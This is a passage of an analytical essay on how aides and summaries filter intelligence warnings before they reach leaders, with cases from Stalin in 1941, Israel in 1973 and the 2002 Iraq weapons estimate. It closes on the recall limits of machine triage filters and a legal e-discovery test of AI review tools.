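Richard Armitage, a deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, did not want the intelligence chief briefing the president every day, "because you bond with your client". A briefer who depends on a reader's goodwill may hesitate to bring bad news. Sanner denied that this had happened to her. She called herself "the skunk at the garden party" and said that Trump was never upset with her for disagreeing during his first term. In his second term, two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts were careful not to write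 assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation, according to The Straits Times. They did not name the topics. Assessments that analysts avoid writing never reach the editors and briefers who choose what the president sees.

Short formats remove reasoning as well as detail. Bolten complained that items often jumped from one small piece of evidence to a conclusion, leaving out the steps between, "maybe for purposes of brevity". He also thought that professionals who had long hunted for evidence could overrate a scrap when they finally got one. The brief has favored such scraps, since many of its items are secretly collected fragments with a few paragraphs of context.

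In 2025, assembly of the brief moved from CIA headquarters to Gabbard's office, which revived the question of who could slant it. Officials said the move would strengthen her office and make the intelligence more "timely and actionable". Sanner expected delays and mistakes because the editors, graphics staff and technical support all worked at the CIA. But she favored closer contact between the brief's staff and the national intelligence officers, whom she had asked to check whether a dissent was valid.

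She told The Cipher Brief that someone who wanted a "thumb on the scale" did not need to move anything, because a superior could tell the briefer to skip an item or contradict the briefer in front of the president. Reuters has since described the brief as led by ODNI, but that does not establish where the editors are now based.

How often the president hears the brief also matters. Politico counted 12 briefings in roughly the first hundred days of Trump's second term. The White House responded that his security team kept him constantly informed. Sanner thought Trump needed three a week. Clinton also took few oral briefings, but he read the document, so he could still learn what his aides failed to mention.

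### What nobody wrote down

The public record of the brief is large for the early years, though getting it released took a long fight. The Kennedy and Johnson collection contains 2,483 documents, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified papers, and the CIA has released about 2,500 more from the Nixon and Ford years. *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the CIA argued in court, shortly before the Nixon Library released Marshall's memorandum, that virtually nothing about the brief could become public even after decades.

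Those collections hold the finished issues. Some papers also carry a note that the president saw them, such as a Kissinger memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *China, January–September 1971*, but the note does not show how closely he read them. An oral briefing may leave no text at all. For the years after 1977, historians depend mainly on interviews with people who received the brief or made it. Almost all of them praised the briefers, but they could not have objected to the omission of reports they had never heard of.

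Rejected items are harder to trace. Godfrey's account lists the topics under consideration by mid-morning, but the issue it describes was hypothetical and the censors blanked out the list. A historian could in principle compare one day's incoming cables with the next morning's brief to see what the staff passed over, but this would not show reports that officers abroad never sent or assessments that analysts decided not to propose.

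## Inquiries into aides who filtered warnings: 1941 and 1973

Rejected reports are easier to trace after a disaster, because investigators and historians search the files and question the people who handled them. Two surprise attacks have left unusually full records: Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. In both cases, the leader received warnings through an intelligence chief. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Joseph Stalin accurate reports of German preparations but added conclusions dismissing them. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, left his superiors believing that a secret warning system was on when it was off.

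### Golikov and the German invasion

Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack him before settling the war with Britain. By one count, he received 87 separate, credible warnings of a German invasion in 1940 and 1941. The CIA historian Steury (2006) cites that count in a review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by David Murphy, a retired CIA officer who worked largely from published Soviet documents.

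Golikov got his post after Stalin dismissed Ivan Proskurov in July 1940. Proskurov had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Under Golikov, some reports never reached Stalin and others reached him in altered form, according to HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy's book. Neither review identifies the missing reports, so it is hard to judge how much they would have added to the warnings that got through.

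The misleading labels are better documented. Russia's Presidential Library lists a report by Golikov, dated 20 March 1941, on possible German operations against the Soviet Union. According to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, an article on a military history site, Soviet intelligence had three versions of the German plan that month, one of them correct, and Golikov's report contained a fourth, fanciful one. Golikov dismissed warnings of invasion as British or German disinformation. Stalin could therefore have the correct plan in front of him while his intelligence chief told him that foreign agents were behind such stories.

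Other warnings reached Stalin without passing through Golikov. Pavel Fitin ran foreign intelligence for the state security commissariat, a separate service. In a memoir excerpted in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Espionage History Archive, 2015), he recalled that an urgent message from Berlin on 16 June gave 22 June as the date of the attack. His service reported it to the leadership at once, and Stalin called him and his superior to a meeting at one the next afternoon. Yet Stalin kept dismissing such warnings until the morning of the invasion, according to Steury.

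Steury concludes from Murphy's evidence that the Soviet services had served Stalin well and that the responsibility for ignoring them was "his and his alone". Stalin also rejected a plain warning from a service Golikov did not control, which weakens the simpler explanation that an aide deceived him. Murphy puts much of the blame on two secret letters in which Hitler assured Stalin that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal an invasion of Britain. Steury acknowledges that some may doubt the letters are genuine, and HistoryNet's reviewer thought Murphy's brief discussion of them raised more questions than it answered.

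The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (*Stalin's Missed Chance*), objects that the evidence looked far less clear at the time. Reports from Berlin often combined a true core with a false detail:

| Date | Report | How it compares with the German plan |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | The Soviet military attaché, Tupikov: Hitler has ordered preparations, and war will come in March | Hitler had signed the invasion plan on 18 December, but it gave 15 May as the approximate date for completing preparations |
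| 4 January 1941 | A follow-up cites a secret order that the source had not seen, and expects war in spring, once Germany has beaten Britain | The plan called for defeating the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended |
| 25 April 1941 | Tupikov: war is certain within the year | Correct, but he gave no date or single scenario |
| 16 June 1941 | Fitin's Berlin office: the attack will come on 22 June | Correct |

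The January report must have been especially misleading, because it confirmed that Hitler meant to attack but also supported Stalin's belief that he would deal with Britain first. Meltyukhov adds that editors of the published collections tended to choose reports that later events confirmed. The 87 credible warnings are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many false or contradictory reports arrived with them. Meltyukhov also holds the disputed view that Stalin was planning his own attack on Germany, but his point about selection does not depend on it. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, also acknowledges that the incoming reports were not all consistent.

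Contradictory reports can explain Stalin's doubts in March 1941 better than his inaction in June. By June he had a date for the German invasion, and he had been letting German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory to avoid provoking Hitler.

Politics has shaped accounts of the 1941 invasion ever since. According to Meltyukhov, Soviet historians blamed Stalin when Khrushchev was in power and contradictory intelligence when Brezhnev was. In *H-Diplo Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky et al., 2019), the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky argues that Stalin himself helped create the accepted account to excuse his failure to foresee the invasion.

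### Zeira and the silent devices

Zeira believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". In case the theory was wrong, Israel also had listening devices in Egypt that officials called the "special means of collection". Their exact nature is still a state secret, according to a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018) discuss in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15*.

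From June 1973 military intelligence used the devices only intermittently because it feared Egypt would find them, and only Zeira could order their activation, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Menachem Digli, who headed the collection department, repeatedly asked Zeira to switch them on, according to testimony in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Zeira refused until the day before the war. Digli later testified that he was not certain war was coming but thought the situation unusual enough to use every available means, according to Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War*.

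Zeira's superiors did not know about the refusals. David Elazar, the chief of staff, asked him four or five days before the war whether the devices were on, and Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, asked later that week. Both came away believing they were on, according to Bar-Joseph's account in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. A witness testified that military intelligence also kept at least one report from Elazar because it seemed illogical, though it passed on a similar one two days later. No rule specified which reports had to go to the heads of the army, so intelligence commanders used their own judgment.

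The false belief that the devices were on made their silence reassuring. Suppose a leader puts the chance of war at 20 percent, and that working devices would detect preparations four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If the devices are on and pick up nothing, the chance of war drops to about 5 percent. If they are off, their silence carries no information, and an official who wrongly thinks they are on will put the chance at about 5 percent when it is still 20.

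Elazar and Dayan did know about the Arab buildup, and it made Elazar uneasy. By the eve of the war, Arab tanks outnumbered the Israeli tanks facing them by as much as eight to one. A senior Egyptian source working for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had also warned of war. The leaders still expected several days' notice of an attack and got about ten hours. They share the blame for discounting what they could see. But Elazar and Dayan, unlike Stalin, were given a false answer when they asked a question that should have revealed the problem.

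The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. On 2 April 1974 the commission called for the dismissal of Elazar, Zeira, three of Zeira's officers and the general in charge of the southern front, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. All six were soldiers, but Golda Meir, the prime minister, resigned about a week later.

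Historians still dispute whether Zeira lied. Bar-Joseph accuses him of deliberately misleading Elazar and Dayan. According to Ynet's *Eli Zeira, IDF intelligence chief widely blamed for Yom Kippur War failure*, the commission heard Zeira five times and at the last hearing confronted him with senior officials' testimony that contradicted his own. Ynet adds that the commission's members criticized him especially for not knowing that some of the special means were not working. That is a lesser charge than deceit, and it is hard to reconcile with Digli's testimony that Zeira kept refusing to turn them on.

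In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz reconsiders whether Zeira misled his superiors on purpose and asks how likely the devices were to have given a useful warning. The full title leaves Zeira only "the hands", which implies that Dayan had a larger part in the decision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Zeira wrote to the commission, "I do not shirk from this responsibility". But according to the Israeli heritage site Moreshet, he blamed others in the 2004 edition of his book and claimed that the Egyptian source was a double agent, a claim on which opinions vary.

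Digli's testimony is good evidence that the devices were off because Zeira kept them off. What Zeira told Elazar and Dayan is less certain, because both men had reason to prefer an account in which he deceived them. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), even Bar-Joseph calls Zeira's motive a mystery that is unlikely to be fully solved. A psychological study found that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority.

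### How fear, loyalty or a theory labels a report

When a report contradicts what a leader expects, the aide who handles it has to decide whether the expectation or the report is wrong. He can nearly always find a reason to doubt the report. The source may be exaggerating, an enemy may have planted it, or the troops may be on exercise. He then passes the report to the leader as an example of deception or withholds it, and the next warning becomes easier to dismiss. Steury writes that Stalin eventually became so sure of a plot to deceive him that he took any ambiguity in a warning as confirmation of it.

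Fear can lead aides to filter warnings. Stalin's purges had removed senior officers from the army and security services, and their inexperienced successors were afraid to challenge him, according to Genevieve Lester's review in Jervis and colleagues. His regime shot Proskurov in October 1941, while Golikov prospered. Loyalty can have the same effect. In 1950, Charles Willoughby, Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, selected information that supported the general's belief that China would stay out of the Korean War. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, he insisted that they were North Koreans, and when he could no longer deny that Chinese units were there, he called them volunteers.

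An aide who sincerely shares the leader's theory needs neither motive. Golikov may have been such an aide: Weapons and Warfare concludes only that he either accepted Stalin's view or pandered to it. Stalin could not have told the difference from the text, but the remedies differ. Protection from punishment might make a frightened aide more candid, but it would do nothing for a convinced one, whose errors are more likely to come to light if someone with a different theory reads the same reports. (A language model has no career to protect, though whether it would adapt to a leader's views is a separate question.)

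A second route to the leader can also help. On 12 October 1973, six days into the war, Mossad officials bypassed the normal channels to reach their chief during a meeting of Meir's inner circle. They told him that Egypt was preparing a new offensive, and the warning gave Israel time to get ready.

In the border case, a frightened or convinced aide could send the leader the full twelfth report with a note that a rival service had probably planted it. The leader would then be likely to ignore the report even though nothing had been cut from it.

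### The CIA's withdrawn products

American officials and former officials now disagree about who should enforce objectivity in intelligence analysis. On 20 February 2026 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered the agency to retract or substantively revise 19 finished intelligence products. The CIA (2026) announced that the products had fallen short of analytic standards and had not been independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of products from the past decade, and an internal review under Michael Ellis, the deputy director, reached the same conclusion.

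The agency released redacted versions of three reports. They covered women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and how contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development (2020). Ratcliffe said the agency had to correct the record whenever it found that analysts had compromised their rigor.

The experience of 1973 offers some support for an outside review. Analysts who share an outlook may not notice how it shapes their judgments, while outsiders may. But this board advises the president, and analysts are supposed to be independent of his political views too.

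A former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, who now teaches at Georgia Tech, read the three released products and found no case for withdrawing them. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the former reviewer argues that they make clear judgments, cite their reporting and recommend no policy. Analysts write about sensitive topics because policymakers ask about them, so the choice of topic is not evidence of bias. The former reviewer worries most that the retractions will teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. Outsiders cannot test either side's claims about the other 16 products. If the CIA published them with the reviewers' reasons, readers could see whether any had favored the administration's views.

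Critics worry more about the firing of intelligence officers than about the retractions. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. Julia Curlee gave a vice president the daily brief and served on the National Security Council staff under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. She also accuses the White House of declassifying selected raw reporting in July 2026 to support claims of election interference that finished analysis would not support. If she is right, the White House made the raw reports more persuasive by releasing them without the analysts' assessment.

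Some evidence suggests that analysts feel pressure. The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity surveys staff every year. People who described the unpublished results to The Atlantic said the number of staff worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump returned to office (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, 2026). The survey is voluntary and the number of respondents is unknown, so the rise could partly reflect who chose to answer. It also measures concern, not how many judgments analysts softened or left unwritten.

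Ratcliffe argues that analysts may sincerely share a bias, and his critics argue that they may be afraid. Both could be true, and a review that corrected some biased products could still frighten the analysts who write the next ones.

### What inquiries leave out

An inquiry can reconstruct one failure in great detail. The Agranat Commission could call witnesses and compare their accounts, which mattered because so much of the case depended on what Zeira had told Elazar and Dayan. But inquiries usually follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often aides filter reports. If an intelligence chief dismissed a hundred alarms and was wrong about one, investigators would study that one and condemn the theory behind it, although the theory had been right 99 times.

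Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failures over Iran's revolution and Iraq's weapons, admits in a work with colleagues that he urged others to examine successes as well as failures but did not do so himself. Without successes for comparison, a researcher cannot tell whether fear or a fixed theory causes failures or is simply common in intelligence work.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott tried to correct this by comparing each surprise with a later episode in the same war. In the autumn of 1941 Stalin accepted intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and moved troops west to defend Moscow. They argue that he had learned from the surprise in June. Erik Dahl replies that their evidence for this is largely that Stalin listened the second time. Jeffrey Friedman points out that finding out that an attack will not happen is a different task from finding out that one will. He adds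 that the book may portray leaders too negatively because it includes only cases that began with a failure.

The advisory board's review of CIA products covered hundreds of reports, most of which presumably had no connection to a disaster. That makes it a better sample of ordinary work than a commission's study of a single case. But the board reviewed only finished products, so it could not judge what analysts had left out.

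## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate: how caveats and dissents were lost between versions

Historians can compare several versions of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, because officials condensed it for the president and rewrote it for the public. The president's daily brief covered the same subjects. The agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear program. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, called these assessments "all wrong" in its *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to revive the nuclear program after 1991.

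### The versions

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the estimate in September 2002, during the debate over war. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They finished this one in weeks instead of the usual months. Readers met its contents in five forms:

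- **The full text**, classified and about 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length.
- **The key judgments**, which open the full text.
- **The President's Summary**, a single classified page. The National Intelligence Council's staff wrote it, and the heads of the agencies approved it.
- **The white paper**, which the CIA published on 4 October 2002, days before Congress voted on the use of force.
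- **The President's Daily Brief**, which carried short items on Iraq before and after the estimate.

The white paper was only partly a summary of the estimate. The National Security Council had asked for a public paper in May, months before the senators made their request. Officials later merged a draft of that paper with declassified parts of the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Some wording that seems to have been altered from the estimate may therefore be older than the estimate's own wording.

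The key judgments left out some of the caveats in the full text. Lurie (2015) noted, when a fuller version came out, that the full text repeatedly includes phrases such as "credible evidence is limited". A RAND study quoted by Business Insider found that qualifiers dropped out of the draft as it moved up the chain. John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, said in 2004 that the estimate needed more caveats, particularly in its key judgments.

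### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized overseas. CIA analysts thought the tubes would become rotors, the spinning cylinders in the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes' dimensions and alloy matched those of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center judged them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

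In the *Key Judgments* (2002), "most agencies" find "compelling evidence" of a nuclear program in the tubes and other purchases. The Energy Department's dissent, that the tubes "probably are not part of the program", follows immediately in parentheses. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, has a separate box at the end, and a note in the opening paragraph directs readers to it. INR finds it "far more likely" that the tubes were for another purpose, because Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that did not suggest centrifuges, and had made little effort to keep the purchases secret.

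The phrase "most agencies" was accurate but hid a weakness in the majority's case. The NSA, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite imagery sided with the CIA on a question about centrifuge engineering. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but based this on other evidence, including reports of uranium purchases in Africa that no other agency gave much weight. Counting it simply as part of the majority would hide the fact that the government's nuclear experts rejected the majority's main evidence.

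Accounts of the one-page President's Summary conflict. Jehl (2004), in *Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper*, cited congressional officials who said it contained "none of the dissents". The officials relied on notes by Senate staff members who had read the page but could not keep a copy. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, quoted a line from the page given to George W. Bush, according to which INR and the Energy Department believed the tubes "more likely are intended for conventional weapons uses".

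The commission's report supports Waas. It quotes INR's judgment in the President's Summary that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". The summary therefore included at least one dissent, and Jehl's sources were wrong about that. This quotation covers the nuclear program as a whole, so Waas is the only source for the wording on the tubes. If he quoted it correctly, the summary kept the disagreement and named both dissenters, while their reasons were in the longer text.

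The CIA's white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), reported the disagreement but not who disagreed. It said most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, "but some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs". The public could not have known that "some" included the government's leading nuclear experts. An earlier CIA assessment had likewise attributed the rocket theory to "some" in the intelligence community, but identified the Army center, which agreed with the CIA, as the "national experts" on conventional weapons.

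After the estimate, the CIA continued to tell senior officials that the agencies disagreed, but it also suggested that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". This made the theory almost impossible to disprove, because any evidence for rockets then counted as evidence of deceit. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that Iraq had to hide that it was the buyer in either case, because it was barred from importing any military items.

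### The drones

The agencies judged that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent". The key judgments include the dissent of the Air Force's intelligence director, who argued that the drone's small size "strongly suggests a primary role of reconnaissance", although it could carry biological weapons.

The white paper says "most analysts believe" the drone was probably intended for biological attack. The word "most" is the only trace of the Air Force's dissent, and the passage does not mention the Air Force, reconnaissance or any alternative view. The white paper therefore leaves out more of this dissent than of the one on the tubes. It also adds the phrase "especially if used for delivery" of chemical and biological agents to the warning that drones could threaten Iraq's neighbors and the United States. But its key judgments omit one alarming claim,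 that an Iraqi network had tried to buy route-planning software that could help target the United States.

The published quotations from the President's Summary concern the nuclear program, so they do not show whether Bush saw the Air Force's view of the drones in that document. The inquiries' published findings also leave unclear what his daily briefs included about that view. He cited the drones in a televised speech on 7 October 2002.

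### "We judge"

Phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" tell a reader that a statement is the analysts' inference, not an observed fact. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), the white paper's writers removed them from five key findings. A comparison of the texts shows that the doubt sometimes survived in another word or moved to another place:

| Estimate | White paper | What changed |
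|---|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs | "Iraq has continued" them | An inference became a fact |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" those four | The doubt now covered only which agents |
| "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" | "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons" | The doubt stayed, in a plainer word |
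| "we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them | A limit on American knowledge became an Iraqi action |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Specific information "is yet to be uncovered" | The caveat moved into the discussion and now implied that there was something to find |
| "little specific information" on a chemical stockpile of probably 100 to 500 tons | "probably" a "few hundred metric tons" | The caveat went, and the range moved into the discussion |

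The white paper kept the word "probably" in its claim that Saddam did not have nuclear weapons, but stated without qualification that he was making chemical weapons.

Officials told the Senate committee that they had removed "we" for "purely" stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. That doesn't explain why the doubt was also removed, since a word such as "probably" could have preserved it. Security may have been another reason. In the *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* (Tenet 2002), dated 7 October, Tenet wrote that declassification had to avoid giving Saddam a guide to American intelligence "capabilities and shortcomings". He was defending the agency's general practice, not the cuts in the white paper. But a caveat is often an admission of a shortcoming, so a rule against revealing shortcomings will tend to remove caveats.

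The classified text listed ways Iraq could deliver biological agents, and the white paper added "including potentially against the US Homeland". Secrecy does not explain such additions. Tenet and the official who oversaw the estimate could not tell Senate staff who inserted the words. The white paper also dropped the box of confidence ratings, which included "low confidence" on when Saddam would use such weapons.

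Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction". Most made Iraq look more dangerous, but Carnegie's comparison includes some that made it look less so. For example, the white paper omitted the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

### What the two inquiries found

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reporting (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). It also criticized the agencies for failing to explain their uncertainty to policymakers. It concluded that removing the caveats from the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that could not read the original estimate.

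The WMD Commission was harsher about the President's Daily Brief than about the estimate, though it saw only a limited selection of the briefs. The White House (2005) quoted its finding that the briefs used "more alarmist" and "less nuanced" language. The White House had a motive to quote this, because a newspaper had suggested that Bush saw better intelligence than Congress did. But the commission itself found that titles were sometimes more alarming than the text beneath them, that some items relied on a known fabricator months after a warning about him, and that others attributed a claim to several sources when it rested very heavily on one.

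Repetition made the evidence look stronger. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely true as false, and one report doubles the odds in its favor, raising its probability to 67 percent. Five such reports from independent sources would raise it to 97 percent. If all five come from the same man, the probability should stay close to 67 percent, but a reader who does not know this may put it at 97 percent.

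Readers could also cause the repetition. When a policymaker asked a briefer a question, the answer often went out in the same format as the brief. One official's intense interest in Iraq could produce a stream of items, and their volume might then convince other officials that the subject was urgent. The commission thought the earlier briefs might have led policymakers to overestimate the confidence levels in the later estimate.

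Neither inquiry found that political pressure had shaped the analysis. The commission relied partly on analysts' assurances that they had never changed a judgment under pressure, which is limited evidence because few people would readily admit to it. The commission also lacked the authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

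### Whether the missing caveats changed the decision

The best evidence that caveats mattered comes from Colin Powell, the secretary of state. He removed doubtful claims while preparing his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, and he told his audience that experts disagreed about the tubes. He had heard that dissent, which came partly from his own department. But he did not hear the serious doubts about "Curveball", the source behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. If he had, he might well have cut that claim, which would have changed the speech, though not necessarily the decision to invade.

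The case that the lost caveats mattered is stronger for Congress and the public than for the president. Priest (2004) pointed out in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* that the white paper was the only comprehensive assessment the public received before the war. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but had only days to do so before they voted. How many would have voted differently is unknown.

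Bush and his advisers had taken a public position before the estimate existed. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) reports that Vice President Dick Cheney cited the tubes as "irrefutable evidence" in September 2002. Congress, not the White House, requested the estimate. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in July 2003 that any doubts behind the estimate "were not communicated to the president". The President's Summary contradicts her at least on INR's dissent. Waas's sources said that Tenet handed Bush the page and that Bush read it in front of him. Within a week Bush cited the tubes in a speech without mentioning the disagreement.

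In January 2003 Bush read another one-page summary, on whether Saddam would attack the United States. According to Waas, the agencies agreed that he was unlikely to do so unless war threatened his regime or he wanted revenge for an attack. In his State of the Union address that month, Bush argued against waiting until the threat was imminent, so his case for war did not depend on Saddam being likely to attack unprovoked.

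The missing caveats explain little about the president's nuclear claims, because he had received at least one dissent and made the claims anyway. Even with every cut restored, the estimate would not have been reassuring, because the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. The caveat most likely to have changed a reader's mind was that these judgments rested on very little evidence, and the commission found that the agencies had failed to say so even in the full estimate. The daily briefs may have had more influence than the estimate, since Bush had been receiving them for far longer, but the commission could not investigate what he concluded from them.

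### The reforms

Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in December 2004, before the WMD Commission reported. The commission recommended that the director, not the head of the CIA, have final authority over the daily brief. It also advised against having the director prepare or attend every briefing, because current news would crowd out longer-term work. In its chapter on reform, the commission called it "dubious" that the brief in its existing form was the right way to inform a president, but it left the format to Bush.

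The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first version of Directive 203 in 2007. Its rules on sources, assumptions and disagreements address failures in the Iraq estimate. An analyst who followed them could not present Curveball's account as established fact or attribute the Energy Department's dissent only to "some".

The standards do less to show how much weight a dissent deserves. The commission reported a criticism that the estimate process was "inappropriately democratic" because the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, even on subjects where one knew much more than the other. Even if a text names every dissenting agency, a busy reader may still judge the dissent by counting votes. Standards for analysts also cannot make a president repeat their doubts in a speech.

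### A human baseline

Few intelligence summaries can be checked against their source as thoroughly as the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate. The US government released the classified estimate's key judgments in July 2003. Fuller versions of the classified text followed in 2015 and 2018, according to The Black Vault's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. An Australian parliamentary committee's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the passages in the classified text that were missing from the public one.

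A researcher could give the 2002 estimate to a language model, ask for a one-page summary and a public version, and count the caveats and dissents lost in each. The white paper named none of the three dissenting agencies in more than 20 pages, while the one-page President's Summary, if Waas quoted it correctly, named both agencies that dissented on the tubes. Lack of space therefore cannot explain the white paper's omission. Its writers had a different audience and had to protect secrets, so a fair test would give the model the same instructions about both.

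The comparison has limits. The white paper's writers were in a hurry and partly reusing an older draft, so they may have done worse than editors normally would. A model may also have learned from its training data which dissents turned out to be right, which would make it look more careful than it would be with an unfamiliar document. Researchers would need to repeat the test on less widely discussed estimates.

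A summary could get a perfect score and still repeat the false claim about mobile weapons plants. The key judgments state flatly that "Baghdad has mobile facilities" for making biological agents. Virtually all the information came from Curveball, who had made it up. A human or machine summarizer could have copied that sentence exactly, and readers would have seen no sign that the claim depended on one man.

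## Tests of machine triage, and of material planted to mislead it

Historians could compare the versions of the 2002 Iraq estimate, but few people read what triage software rejects. Lawyers and medical researchers have read the rejected material in their own fields for years. Their results are the best public evidence on machine triage, because no intelligence agency appears to have published its own figures.

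### How a filter ranks reports

A triage filter scores each incoming item for likely importance and sorts the items by score. Some filters look for words that analysts have listed. Others learn from thousands of old reports that analysts have marked as important or unimportant, and give a new report a high score if it resembles the important ones. A language model can instead score each report against a written description, such as "signs that troops are preparing to attack". Analysts then choose a cutoff and read only the items that score above it.

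Recall is the share of important items that the filter passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of unimportant items that it passes. Lowering the cutoff raises both, so analysts catch more but also have more to read.

Suppose 100,000 items arrive in a day and 50 of them matter. A filter with 95 percent recall passes 47 or 48 of the 50. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, it also passes about 1,000 of the other 99,950. This cuts the analysts' reading by 99 percent, to about 1,050 items, of which roughly one in 22 matters. But the filter would also drop two or three items that matter each day, or about 900 a year, and nothing in its output would show that they existed.

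Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this loss. The filter in the example sorts 99 percent of items correctly, but a filter that discarded everything would be right about 99.95 percent of the time. The analysts could recover some lost items by lowering the cutoff, but if that raised the false alarm rate to 10 percent, they would have about 10,000 items to read each day and would probably want another filter.

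### Why unprecedented warnings are the likeliest to be dropped

The two or three lost items are unlikely to be a random sample of the 50. A filter trained on old reports will tend to miss an event that resembles none of them. A filter that follows a written description has the same weakness, because the writer can only describe dangers that somebody has thought of.

High average recall can hide poor recall on unfamiliar items. Suppose 45 of the 50 important items each day are of familiar kinds and five are not. A filter that passed 99 percent of the familiar items and only 59 percent of the unfamiliar ones would still have 95 percent recall. It would lose about two unfamiliar items a day and about one familiar item every two days.

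This would be hard to detect in a test, because unprecedented items are rare in test collections too. If a collection contains only five, a filter that catches 55 percent of such items on average will catch all five about one time in twenty.

The examples can also teach the filter a mistaken theory. In the border case, the neighbor may have held exercises every autumn, and each year some source may have predicted an attack. If analysts marked those reports as unimportant once the troops went home, the software would give the twelfth report a low score. Before the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence officers knew they held a theory about when Egypt would fight, but a filter trained on their decisions would have applied that theory without anyone having stated it.

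### Legal review

Each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over the documents relevant to the case, which a company may have to find among millions. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) classes this work, known as e-discovery, as a "full-recall" task because lawyers need every relevant document, not just the best few. E-discovery is therefore closer to warning intelligence than an ordinary web search is.

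In 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested two products from the vendor Relativity on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. One, a machine-learning tool, ranks documents for human reviewers. The other, aiR, uses generative AI to label each document according to written instructions. Contract lawyers read every document, including the 10,595 that the machine-learning tool had not selected. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Of those 73, aiR had identified 87.7 percent and the machine-learning tool 64.4 percent.

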